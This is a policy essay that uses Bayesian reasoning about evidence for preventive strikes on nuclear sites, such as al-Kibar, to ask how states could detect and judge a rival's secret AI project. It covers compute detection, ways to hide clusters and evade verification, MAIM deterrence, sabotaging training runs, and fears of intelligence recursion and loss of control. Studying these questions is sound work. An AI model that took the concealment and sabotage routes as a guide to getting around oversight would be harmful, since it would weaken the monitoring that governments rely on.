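The possibility of planted evidence limits how much any photograph can prove. In the worked example, the pictures were 100 times more likely if the building was a reactor. That could mean spies had a 50 percent chance of getting such pictures if the reactor was real, and somebody had a 1 in 200 chance of planting convincing fakes if it was not. If the chance of planting was really 1 in 10, the likelihood ratio drops to 5 and p drops to 25 percent, and the neighbor should not strike.

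Checking photographs against something a forger could not have seen or controlled helps show whether they are genuine. American analysts did this when they matched the photographs of al-Kibar to their own satellite images. Sharper photographs would not help, because a competent forger can supply as much detail as anyone wants. Several reports from the same source should count as one.

R. V. Jones, who ran British scientific intelligence in the Second World War, held that disaffected nationals are usually the least reliable source on an enemy's weapons and that analysts must always check what they report. In *A Failure of Imagination* (2006), the anthropologist Scott Atran lists this among the lessons that officials forgot before the invasion of Iraq. Curveball, the defector who invented the mobile laboratories, is an example of such an unreliable source. The Iranian exiles who exposed Natanz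 in 2002 were also disaffected nationals, but their claim was correct. Their hostility to the regime was a reason to check the claim, and inspectors could do so by visiting the site.

Jones also wanted intelligence agencies to keep unchecked reports away from political leaders, because half-truths often lead to hasty action. This is sound when there is time to check, but if a reactor is months from starting, a leader may reasonably want to see a report immediately, with a warning that it is unchecked.

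A suspected state's enemies are the most obvious suspects for planting evidence of a bomb, but the state itself may have a motive. In *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018) consider a government without a bomb that wants to provoke an attack to win support at home and abroad. The CIA's red team raised a similar possibility when it suggested that Assad had built a fake reactor for somebody to bomb. It is hard to think of a ruler who has done this, and most would surely find it too risky.

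A government with a real weapons program has a much more ordinary motive for planting evidence, which is to make the program appear to have stopped. An agency that checks only alarming reports for deception will therefore sometimes believe that an active program has ended. American analysts seem to have understood this in 2007, when they checked whether Iran had planted the evidence that it had halted its weapons work.

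### Do leaders reason this way?

Even many pieces of evidence can fail to persuade analysts who have already ruled out what the evidence suggests. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) notes that Israel had ample intelligence before the Yom Kippur War of 1973 that Egypt and Syria meant to attack. Israeli analysts gave it less weight than their preconception that no such attack would come. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a starting probability of zero, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero.

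A deeper objection is that nobody knows the numbers. Friedman (2019) observes in *War and Chance* that the most important judgments in international politics also tend to be the most subjective, and that no known method can reliably predict the outbreak of wars. Analysts can at least argue from pictures about the chance that a building is a reactor. There is no comparable way to measure how much a Syrian bomb would have harmed Israel, and the threshold depends heavily on that figure.

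Uncertainty about the future can also make war less likely. *Peaceful Uncertainty* argues that models of preventive war assume states know how the balance of power will shift, when states actually have to estimate it from past and present capabilities. When the model includes this uncertainty, it predicts fewer wars. A government that is unsure how much a rival's bomb would hurt it, and expects to learn more, has a reason to wait, which the threshold rule omits.

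Because of these objections, the rule cannot describe how cabinets decide or calculate the right answer, but it can still show what someone who favors a strike must believe. With C still at 20 and F at 10, an adviser who wants to attack when p is only 5 percent must think that L is at least 590, nearly 30 times C. Berger made this kind of argument when he defended the attack on al-Shifa by saying that nobody could risk nerve gas in the New York subway. The adviser's colleagues can then ask whether the danger is that large and whether the strike would remove it. If the adviser insists that the loss would be unlimited, the threshold falls to zero and the evidence no longer matters, which is a good reason to be suspicious of the argument.

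The rule also compares a strike only with doing nothing. Most of the discoveries that did not lead to an attack led to inspections, sanctions or bargaining. If diplomacy alone could avert half the neighbor's loss without drawbacks, a strike would be worth only the other half, and the neighbor's threshold would rise from 27 to 50 percent. Much of the argument between Olmert and Bush was about how much diplomacy could achieve, and they could not have resolved it with photographs of a reactor.

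### What the rule leaves out

A strike can pass the threshold and still be illegal. The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force except in self-defense against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Some lawyers would also allow a state to act first against an imminent attack, but p is only the probability that a program exists. Even if p were 100 percent, a strike on a half-built reactor would be preventive rather than a response to an imminent attack.

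Jelnov and colleagues do include the damage that striking an innocent target would do to the attacker's legitimacy, but only as one disadvantage to weigh against the benefits. A strike can still be unlawful even if its benefits to the government outweigh its disadvantages.

The neighbor's threshold of 27 percent is also troubling because a government that attacked whenever p was just above it would hit something other than a weapons program nearly three times out of four. The formula allows this because it includes only the attacker's losses. The deaths of the workers at al-Kibar would be included only to the extent that Israel treated them as a loss.

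## What could a rival government discover about a secret AI project?

Analysts could identify the building at al-Kibar from photographs because Syria had put a whole reactor in one place, they could compare it with North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and hardly any innocent building contains such parts. A spy inside a rival's AI project would probably have none of these advantages. The project may occupy several sites, nobody has seen a finished example of the system that governments fear, and the same computers can train that system or answer customers' questions.

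Developers train each leading AI model by running around 10^26 calculations, known as compute, on specialized chips in data centers. Training produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model. Its capability also depends on the algorithms, data and researchers, which are much easier to hide than the chips. AI development is opaque to the extent that outsiders cannot reliably judge its capabilities and pace.

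### Data centers, power and chips

Outsiders can measure a large data center fairly well. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026), written for the research group Epoch AI, estimated the capacity of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia from the cooling equipment in satellite images. This works because a building's computers can't use more power than its cooling equipment can remove as heat. The site has three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings, but the buildings in the northern zone had too few cooling towers to support many AI chips. Four buildings in the other zones could supply about 286 megawatts to their computers. Three of the four seemed to be running, based on vapor above a cooling tower and the colored ghosts that moving fan blades leave in the images.

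To estimate computing capacity from power, Cottier and Bye had to infer which chips Huawei had installed, using estimates of its sales and assuming a four-month lag before installation. They estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents (the H100 is an Nvidia chip that analysts use as a unit), with a 90 percent range of 36,000 to 141,000. That range is wide, but even its upper end is only about an eighth of their figure for Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee.

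Huawei wasn't hiding Horinger, and some of the evidence came from its own documents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how detection gets harder as sites shrink. It cites an automated classifier of satellite images that found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. The building descriptions below follow the paper's analysis. The training times are rough calculations that assume each H100-equivalent does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, about 40 percent of the chip's rated maximum.

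| H100-equivalents | Power | Appearance from outside | Time for 10^26 operations | Time for 10^25 operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large cooling plant | 1 month | 3 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building | 10 months | 1 month |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel | 8 years | 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning | 79 years | 8 years |

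If a dangerous model needs 10^26 operations to train, satellites have a good chance of finding any site that could train it in a year or less. But a building that looks like a small hospital could train the model in ten months if it needs only 10^25. These are minimum times, because a project also needs computing power for experiments and for running the finished model.

Electricity records are of limited use in finding a secret data center. Data centers draw steady power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A state can also generate its own power. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculate that 100,000 H100s would draw about 130 megawatts, which is within the range of the reactors on some aircraft carriers. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites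 of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

Investigators can also track AI chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Much of the rest is probably traceable too, which would leave on the order of a million chips unaccounted for. That number would be a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and company filings to identify routes by which restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China. Such records can reveal a purchase before any data center is running, but they may not show where the chips went or what they are used for.

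All of this shows capacity but very little about intent. Fordow's size was a clue to its purpose, but a rival couldn't infer a data center's purpose from its size, because companies have commercial uses for sites of every size. Concealment would be stronger evidence of intent. A large cluster under a mountain would alarm a rival as the false walls at al-Kibar did, but the owner might be hiding it only because the chips were smuggled.

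### Progress that satellites cannot see

Two projects with identical data centers may differ greatly in ability. Kaplan, the chief science officer of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in what models can do. He also says that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute have typically been too high. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that were the most capable of their time, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that some took far fewer, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic now wants regulators to apply their rules for large developers starting at 10^25 operations.

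These are a company's statements about itself, and "most" allows exceptions. A commenter on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN 2026), a forum thread about the disclosure, points out that the figures are consistent with Anthropic's largest models having used more. But many people had studied Anthropic closely from outside, with access to its products, and still overestimated the compute. A foreign agency watching a secret project would have less evidence to work from.

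Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more, but describes these estimates as very uncertain. If the true figure is threefold, a developer whose algorithms are a year ahead could get as much out of Horinger as a competitor could from three such sites. An analyst who counted the chips perfectly but didn't know about that lead would still underestimate what the developer could do with them by a factor of three.

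The research behind such progress can require very little compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that developers needed fewer than 8 H100-equivalents for about half of the innovations used in the models Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. No known method could find every cluster of that size. However, many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers who want to be at the frontier have to test their ideas at a larger scale, which is easier to notice.

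### Models and test results

A released model is the easiest evidence to check, because a rival can use it. But it shows only the minimum its developer can do, since the developer may have a better model that it has not released. Anthropic's published chart of its progress includes unreleased models. In April 2026, the company restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organizations, citing a leap in its hacking ability. In December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found in cryptography. A finding of that kind could fit in a document, and the building where it was made need not look any different. Outsiders know of these advances partly because the companies shared them with customers or the American government, whereas a secret project might have no one to share them with.

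A rival government would learn more from stolen test results, if it knew how to interpret them. One closely guarded number is pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It doesn't measure the effect of the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which developers teach the model to solve problems. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored much worse, with 137 against 149.

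A spy who stole only the loss figures would have missed the improvement in the Claude models. Loss figures could also cause a false alarm. The evaluation group METR estimates that loss at OpenAI has been falling four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than in the previous few years, with no comparable acceleration in measured capability. Researchers disagree about what this means, even with the companies' cooperation. Nobody yet knows what test score would indicate that a state had a lasting advantage over its rivals.

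The weights themselves would be the best evidence of capability, and perhaps the closest equivalent to Othman's photographs from inside al-Kibar. The thieves could run the model and see what it did. They would also have less to fear from forgery, because a project can't plant a model more capable than any it has. But it could let a rival steal an old or weakened model to make itself look further behind than it was. The stolen copy would also show only what the project had achieved by the day of the theft. Unlike the photographs, it would give the thieves much of the capability they were worried about.

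A rival could learn almost nothing from a model's weights about what a government means to do with it. It would need messages or orders, and those can mislead too. Leading American laboratories say they are trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people at nearly everything, and China has declared a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. An intercepted memo that repeated such an ambition would be weak evidence of a secret bid for dominance, because an ordinary company seeking a bigger budget would be almost as likely to produce one. A plan to use a particular model against a particular country would be much rarer and much more informative.

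### Staff, money and people who talk

Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of people could advance the AI frontier. An intelligence agency can watch for hiring, chip rentals, and prominent researchers who stop publishing. These signs suggest that a government has given something a high priority. They are poor evidence of success, since a well-funded project can fail and researchers may stop publishing because their employer wants to protect a product.

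Someone who works on the project could explain what it can do and what its leaders want. Scher proposes rewarding such people, as an American financial regulator does. The regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Scher also suggests asylum for whistleblowers and their families. Both incentives would bring in more true reports, but they would also attract fabricators like Curveball. Analysts can test weights or training records that an informant brings. If the informant only describes a frightening conversation, the account may be true, but analysts would need a second source to confirm it.

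### Arnold's case that states will misread each other

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold makes the most direct argument that states cannot follow each other's AI progress. He criticizes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed form of deterrence in which states threaten to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The threat is of little use unless states can recognize such a bid.

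Arnold's first objection is that governments will watch the wrong things. Chips, compute and data centers are the obvious things to watch, but new algorithms, new model architectures and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter as much. Senior American officials said they were surprised when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, having built it for much less than comparable American models cost.

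Progress may also be so fast that a laboratory makes a breakthrough and uses it before a rival understands what has happened. In the most extreme scenarios, the change takes days or even minutes. A rival would also have many places to watch, since at least a dozen laboratories in the United States are working on frontier models, some of them at several sites. Finally, the spying itself could cause a crisis. A state that catches foreign agents in its laboratory cannot easily tell whether they came to monitor its work or to steal it, and it has good reason to tighten security and spread false information that understates its progress.

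Arnold describes two errors that could follow. In a false alarm, the United States notices that China is stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead in AI, when China is actually preparing a nationwide cloud computing service. The United States then sabotages the project, and China may retaliate. In a missed warning, American agencies overlook a powerful new AI architecture and China reaches superintelligence first. A government that fears a missed warning will be tempted to act on weak evidence. Its rival knows this, and either side may think it has to move first.

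The stockpile is weak evidence. Suppose a country racing for superintelligence would stockpile chips 95 percent of the time, and a country with ordinary plans would do so 60 percent of the time. Seeing the stockpile would then raise a rival's suspicion from 10 percent to only about 15 percent. The invented photographs in the earlier example raised the same suspicion to 92 percent.

Arnold's point about watching the wrong things has held up best, and Kaplan's disclosure strengthens it. DeepSeek is a less troubling example than it first appears, because although the officials missed the work that led up to the release, the company published the model for anyone to examine. The argument about speed is harder to judge because nobody has seen the kind of breakthrough Arnold describes. A larger number of sites makes surveillance more expensive, but it also gives spies more people to recruit and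 more networks to break into.

### Could a large project stay secret?

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, expect states to be able to watch each other, and write of the "relative ease of (cyber) espionage and sabotage" against a rival's project. Arnold doubts this but concedes that security at American laboratories is shockingly lax. Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are probably much harder to infiltrate because of their ties to the government and its freedom to watch its own citizens. China may therefore know much more about American projects than the United States knows about Chinese ones.

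The strongest reason to expect leaks is the number of people involved. Suppose a project employs 500 people and each independently has a 1 percent chance of talking to a foreign agency in a given year. The agency then has about a 99 percent chance of hearing from at least one of them. If strict security cuts each person's chance to 0.1 percent, the agency's chance drops to 39 percent. Spreading the computers over many small sites would not necessarily help keep the project secret. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) points out that a very decentralized network would probably need many accomplices.

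This protection may not last. Scher expects AI systems to do much or perhaps all AI research in the future, and they are easy to copy and harder to find than human researchers. A project that needed only 30 people would have a 26 percent chance of a leak in a year, even at the higher rate. There would also be fewer researchers whose absence from public life someone might notice.

An agency with excellent access can still overlook something. Israel spied on Syria intensively but took six years to find the reactor there. Espionage probably gives a government a good chance of learning that a rival has a large AI project. Judging how capable the latest model is would take much deeper access, which the agency would have to renew every few months.

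### What an agreement would let outsiders check

Companies have begun to publish some of this information themselves. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems. These disclosures might reassure a rival about Anthropic, but a government running a secret project would not volunteer the same figures.

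Governments could instead agree to monitor each other. Koopmanschap and Barten divide that job into tracking new chips, checking what known data centers do, and finding hidden ones. They think tracking new chips is feasible because only a handful of companies make the essential parts. Inspectors could also check known sites and, as a last resort, switch them off. Finding hidden sites is the task most likely to fail as the compute needed for dangerous models falls.

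Even checking known sites is difficult at present. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies log what every chip is doing and that auditors use the logs to verify a slowdown. Dean and Larsen say that their basic method is not robust enough against companies that want to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. For a company with a million H100-equivalents, that would be 60,000, enough to perform 10^26 operations in about seven weeks. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David, in Somerville, 2026) reports that the technical tools for verifying workloads are not ready to deploy. Until the tools are ready, governments that agreed to stop training would probably have to switch their data centers off and check on each other with inspectors and satellites.

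Better inspection also lets inspectors learn things their government could exploit, a problem Coe and Vaynman identified for weapons. Daley (2026) argues in *Proving the Negative* that AI makes this worse, because the analytical tools that help inspectors catch cheating also help them work out secrets from the same records. Daley compares the problem with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, and neither number came from a calculation about earthquakes. The two sides signed a treaty that banned the tests they could detect from a distance and left out underground ones.

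An AI agreement could have a similar gap if it covered large training runs but not research on algorithms. Scher lists 28 measures that might help verify or support limits on such research, including interviews, searches, and AI systems that read a laboratory's code and report only violations. Some are not ready to use. A government reluctant to let inspectors into its data centers would probably object even more to letting them read its researchers' code.

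## Would such a discovery lead to an attack on an AI project?

In 2007 Israel could judge how long it could wait to attack a Syrian reactor by when the reactor was due to start. An AI project may offer its rivals no such date. If its models improve a little every month and outsiders see only part of the improvement, no technical event will stand out as the moment to act. But a government that thought it was level with its rival may get a file from a spy and conclude within a day that it is a year behind. On this reasoning, the date of an attack on an AI project would depend more on a leak or a theft than on the technology.

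*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by Mazarr for the American research organization RAND, draws a more comforting conclusion from gradual progress. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from "a thousand incremental steps", at different speeds in different fields, so neither the United States nor China will face a single moment when the other gains an absolute advantage. That would calm a rival who could watch the steps, but a rival who couldn't might still discover the progress suddenly. Syria spent six years building its reactor, and Israel learned what it was in a week. Mazarr accepts that leaders who expect a sudden advantage might act rashly even if they are wrong about the technology.

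### The threat to sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) defend MAIM, the proposal that Arnold criticized. They argue that a state close to superintelligence would endanger its rivals, because it could use the AI to dominate them, or it could lose control of the AI, which might then destroy everyone. They conclude that rivals will disable the project before it succeeds, and that a government that expects this will hesitate to try.

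They worry most about an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research with no people involved. They imagine an AI that works at 100 times human speed, copied 10,000 times. Even if the copies made research only ten times faster overall, a decade of progress would take a year.

Their proposed responses escalate from spying to general hostilities. The last column is inferred from how easily developers can copy models and is not part of their proposal.

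| Response | Examples from Hendrycks and colleagues | What the target would probably keep |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Spying on developers' messages, devices and buildings | Everything |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights, degrading training runs, making chips fail more often | Its earlier models, but not the lost training time |
| Overt sabotage | Cyberattacks on data centers or power plants, deleting code | Backups and most of its chips |
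| Physical attack | Strikes on data centers or their power plants | Staff, and copies stored elsewhere |
| Broader hostilities | Attacks on many data centers, threats to assets unrelated to AI | Hard to say |

They think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. Training runs are unpredictable even without interference, so a saboteur can hope that the developers will blame bad luck for a failure.

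Espionage is the lowest rung of this ladder and the most likely source of a discovery. The Mossad agents who copied Ibrahim Othman's files in Vienna could not damage the reactor from there, but a spy inside an AI laboratory's network may be able to read an alarming document and sabotage a training run in the same week, and the public might never hear of either.

### Is there a line to cross?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to prevent any development of superintelligence, doubts that states could run such a system. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) says that deterrence usually needs, among other things, a line that the other side cannot avoid crossing and that outsiders can monitor. Fully automated AI research is a poor choice for this line because it comes so late. Some people expect a recursion to move too fast for anyone to notice and respond.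 A state could also approach the line in small steps, each too minor to justify an attack.

Drawing the line earlier brings other problems. A line meant to stop models that are better at AI research would also catch ordinary products, because a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and they can extend a finished model's abilities with further training and tools. Hendrycks and colleagues say that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, because a state would need the inspections to know when to carry out the threat.

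The threat may also be weak. Developers track a training run closely and can restore a saved copy if something spoils it. Even Stuxnet, by MIRI's account, probably affected only about 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's projects, but both sides kept advancing, only more slowly. MIRI would rather set the limit on advanced chip production or on large concentrations of computing power, which outsiders can see, and accept the loss of some of AI's benefits.

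Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, add that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data center as an outrage. Sabotage might also provoke retaliation. They note that the 2018 American nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

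### The defenders' reply

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answered these and other critics that September in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They say that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They write that, by most projections, a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to disrupt it. They also argue that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, because it doesn't depend on retaliation or on knowing who carried out an attack.

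They also deny that deterrence needs precise limits. American generals have suggested that they might answer a destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the American power grid. If talks fail to make a limit clear, the first acts of sabotage can do so.

The comparison with the power grid only partly works. The United States leaves its response to an attack on the grid uncertain, but everyone would know that the power had gone out. With a secret AI project, a state is unsure whether its rival has done anything at all. The example also supports Wildeford and Delaney's argument. If a vague nuclear threat protects the power grid from cyberattack, it may protect data centers too, in which case sabotage is less likely.

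Hendrycks and Khoja are right that an alarming discovery would tempt a government even if nobody had ever proposed MAIM. But they also expect sabotage to become more acceptable under international norms as officials come to understand the danger. That shift would remove the restraint that Wildeford and Delaney describe and make it easier for a government to act on a single document.

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) has been compared to American "preemption" of Iran's nuclear program. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the bombing. An AI laboratory that survived an attack would presumably hide its next project better.

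### RAND on preventive attack

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) considers three scenarios in which states might fight over artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across a broad range of tasks. It concludes that war is unlikely in absolute terms, and that a state seems more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent another state's. The published version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings.

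If Burdette and Demelash are right about the second finding, the danger is greater when a government in the lead learns that a rival is about to catch up than when a government learns it is losing. Most discussions focus on the latter case. Al-Kibar fits the former, since Israel is widely believed to have had the region's only nuclear weapons in 2007.

The newsletter Import AI quotes the framework's four variables, which are the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, how much the attacker would lose by it, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable anyway. A stolen document about a model's abilities bears directly only on the first, so it would do little to make an attack look more effective or less ruinous.

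Covert sabotage is different because it demands much less of the state that carries it out. RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* models the United States and China in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. The two would grow fastest if they cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. Adding the possibility of preemptive strikes makes the rivalry less stable. The result depends on the payoffs assumed, but is compatible with Burdette and Demelash's result, since two states can interfere with each other for years without going to war.

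### An invented case

The following case is invented. On March 1, a government's intelligence service copies an internal evaluation from the network of a rival country's leading AI laboratory. In the evaluation, an unreleased model completed 70 percent of a set of AI research tasks that each take one of the laboratory's researchers about a week. The previous model completed 25 percent. An appendix contains a proposal to run 10,000 copies of the new model on research starting in June.

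Analysts first have to decide whether the document is genuine. The previous model is on sale, so they buy access and give it the same tasks, and it scores about 25 percent. This check is useful but not decisive, because a counterintelligence service planting a false evaluation would also have the tasks and the old model. Chip purchases show that the laboratory could run 10,000 copies, but not that it has a model worth running. By early April the analysts are fairly sure that the document is real.

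An authentic internal evaluation of an AI model can still be wrong, because the researchers are judging their own team's work. They may have picked tasks that suited the model because they wanted a larger share of the laboratory's chips. The photographs of al-Kibar showed the reactor's tubes and steel liner, so a generous description could not have made it look more complete.

Interpreting the evidence takes until late May. Some analysts think that a model which can do 70 percent of the tasks will soon do the rest. Others think the remaining 30 percent are the tasks that limit the pace of research. A red team assigned to argue that the model is an ordinary commercial product can do so easily, because a company would build much the same thing to sell to software firms. By contrast, the best alternative the CIA's red team could suggest in 2007 was a fake reactor. Participants in a RAND exercise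 about a race to AGI, described in *Infinite Potential*, wanted the American government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advance gives its owner a lasting lead. The government in this case has no agreed way to do that.

The government also has to choose which experts to ask. In 2007 the Department of Energy had its own nuclear experts, but many of the people best able to judge an AI evaluation work for companies that compete with the rival laboratory. Those companies might gain from an alarm that brought them subsidies or lighter regulation.

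In June the government consults two allies. One asks where the document came from, and the government won't tell it. The other asks what would happen to its banks and hospitals, which use the rival laboratory's models. President Bush took from April to July to answer the Israelis, and he had only one building to consider. Each conversation also adds people who might talk. If the laboratory learned of the leak, it could copy its model to another site within a day or so, whereas Assad could not have moved his reactor.

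Ministers meet in mid-July. The air force has no plan for destroying the laboratory's data centers, which are spread over several cities, and the rival has nuclear weapons. The intelligence service still has access to the laboratory's network and offers to degrade the next training run. If the laboratory noticed, it would close the breach, and the government would lose its only source of information about the project. The ministers ask for a fresh copy of the evaluation before they decide. If they then took as long to prepare as Israel did, any attack would come in early September, six months after the theft.

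### Six months of AI progress

The evaluation might be badly out of date by September, whereas the photographs of al-Kibar were still a good guide to the reactor when Israel bombed it. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, a report for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on tests of mathematics, science and games has fallen by about 47 percent a quarter since 2023, or roughly 13-fold a year and 3.6-fold in six months. If the research tasks became cheaper at the same rate, the budget that paid for 10,000 copies in March would pay for about 36,000 equally able copies in September.

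The pace varies a good deal around that average. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75 percent score on a science exam. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of achieving that score fell from 30 cents a question to about 0.04 cents. That is about a 750-fold fall, while the average would imply less than 50-fold.

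Other ways of measuring give much slower declines. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, finds that posted prices, adjusted for model quality, roughly halved each year (a fall of 0.73 log points), or fell by a factor of only 1.4 over six months. The price per completed task stopped falling because newer models generate much more text while they reason. Roodman's measure is probably more suitable for this purpose because it tracks the cheapest way to get a fixed result, but it doesn't show how much more capable the best models have become.

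An old evaluation probably understates what the rival can now do, which is reason for more alarm. But the government's own laboratories will also have advanced, and by September they may have matched the model that frightened the ministers in March. The gap between the two countries matters more to the decision than the rival's score, and the document doesn't cover the government's own capabilities. If recursive self-improvement really had begun and research was running ten times faster, the rival would make five years of ordinary progress during six months of checking, and the government would be deciding about a project that no longer resembled the one in the document.

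### What an attack would leave behind

Israel destroyed a reactor that Syria could not copy and had needed North Korean help to build. Bombing an AI laboratory would not destroy copies of a model's weights stored elsewhere, or the researchers' knowledge of how to train another model. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a developer could also rebuild its data centers or move the training elsewhere. Suppose a strike destroyed two-thirds of a country's AI chips, and over the next year better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given result to a third. The remaining chips could then do what the whole stock had done before. The country would still be well behind where it would have been without the strike, but the attacker would only have delayed it, which lowers the value of striking under the threshold rule.

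Finding the targets would be harder too. Mazarr argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. These sites also serve ordinary customers, some probably in the attacker's own country. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to build data centers away from cities and to distinguish dangerous projects from consumer services, but a commercial laboratory has good reasons to run both in the same buildings.

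Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel attacked them, and neither did the targets that Fuhrmann and Kreps studied. Their finding that the prospect of retaliation does little to discourage attacks is therefore a poor guide to whether the United States or China, which both have nuclear weapons, would attack the other.

James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI would not let a state reliably destroy a rival's nuclear forces, because the task is too complicated, nobody could rehearse it, and the defender could hide or scatter its weapons. Leaders of a nuclear-armed state who agree with Fearon would fear a rival's AI less and be more wary of attacking it. But Karl Mueller, of RAND, writes in the same volume that leaders' beliefs about AGI matter more than how close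 it is or what it would do. A document suggesting that a rival's model could disable a nuclear arsenal would therefore be far more dangerous than one about research tasks, even if Fearon were right that the model could not do it.

### Other uses for the secret

A government that steals an evaluation learns which methods worked, so its own laboratories can skip the ones that failed. Attacking may be the worst way to use that knowledge. Mueller suggests that China might be content to spy on the results while American companies do the expensive exploratory work, since its leaders could expect to use AGI more effectively than the United States does. In that case, an attack would destroy the research China was copying.

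Theft is a closely related option. The access used to obtain the evaluation might also reach the weights, and running the model would settle most of the arguments about what it can do. Hendrycks and colleagues count stealing weights as sabotage, which makes sense given their concern with the gap between states. A reply posted under Wildeford and Delaney's article makes the point that theft narrows this gap. Because theft does so by helping the thief, a government that is behind may prefer it to a strike that would only hurt the leader. Israel had no comparable option with Syria's reactor, because copying the plans would not have protected it.

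Publishing the document might put pressure on the rival, as the exposure of Fordow did on Iran. This could work if the laboratory had promised other governments not to automate its research, or if its own public became alarmed. Otherwise the publicity might mainly attract customers and investors. Publication would also reveal to the laboratory that somebody had been inside its network.

Private talks are more likely to succeed if both governments fear losing control of such a system, because the rival might then accept limits in its own interest. The American warning to Iran in June 2024 is not an encouraging precedent, because the weapons research continued.

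The government might also do nothing visible, as Western agencies did at first with Fordow. An agency that can read a laboratory's evaluations every month has a strong reason to stay quiet so that it can keep reading them. This may be the most likely outcome, and outsiders would have no way to know how often it happened. Covert sabotage seems the most likely form of attack. A government would probably bomb data centers only if it believed that the rival was about to gain a lasting and dangerous advantage, that a few sites mattered far more than the rest, and that the rival would not respond with a major war. It could conclude the first from one evaluation, but is unlikely to conclude the other two that way.

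### Would more openness prevent mistakes?

Regular disclosure might make a stolen document less shocking. If both countries published their best models' results on agreed tests every three months, the government in the invented case might have expected a score of 55 or 60 percent in March. A leaked score of 70 percent would then have been worrying but not astonishing. A laboratory could hide its best model, so outsiders would need to check the published figures. A rival would also learn from the figures which abilities to copy and which weaknesses to exploit.

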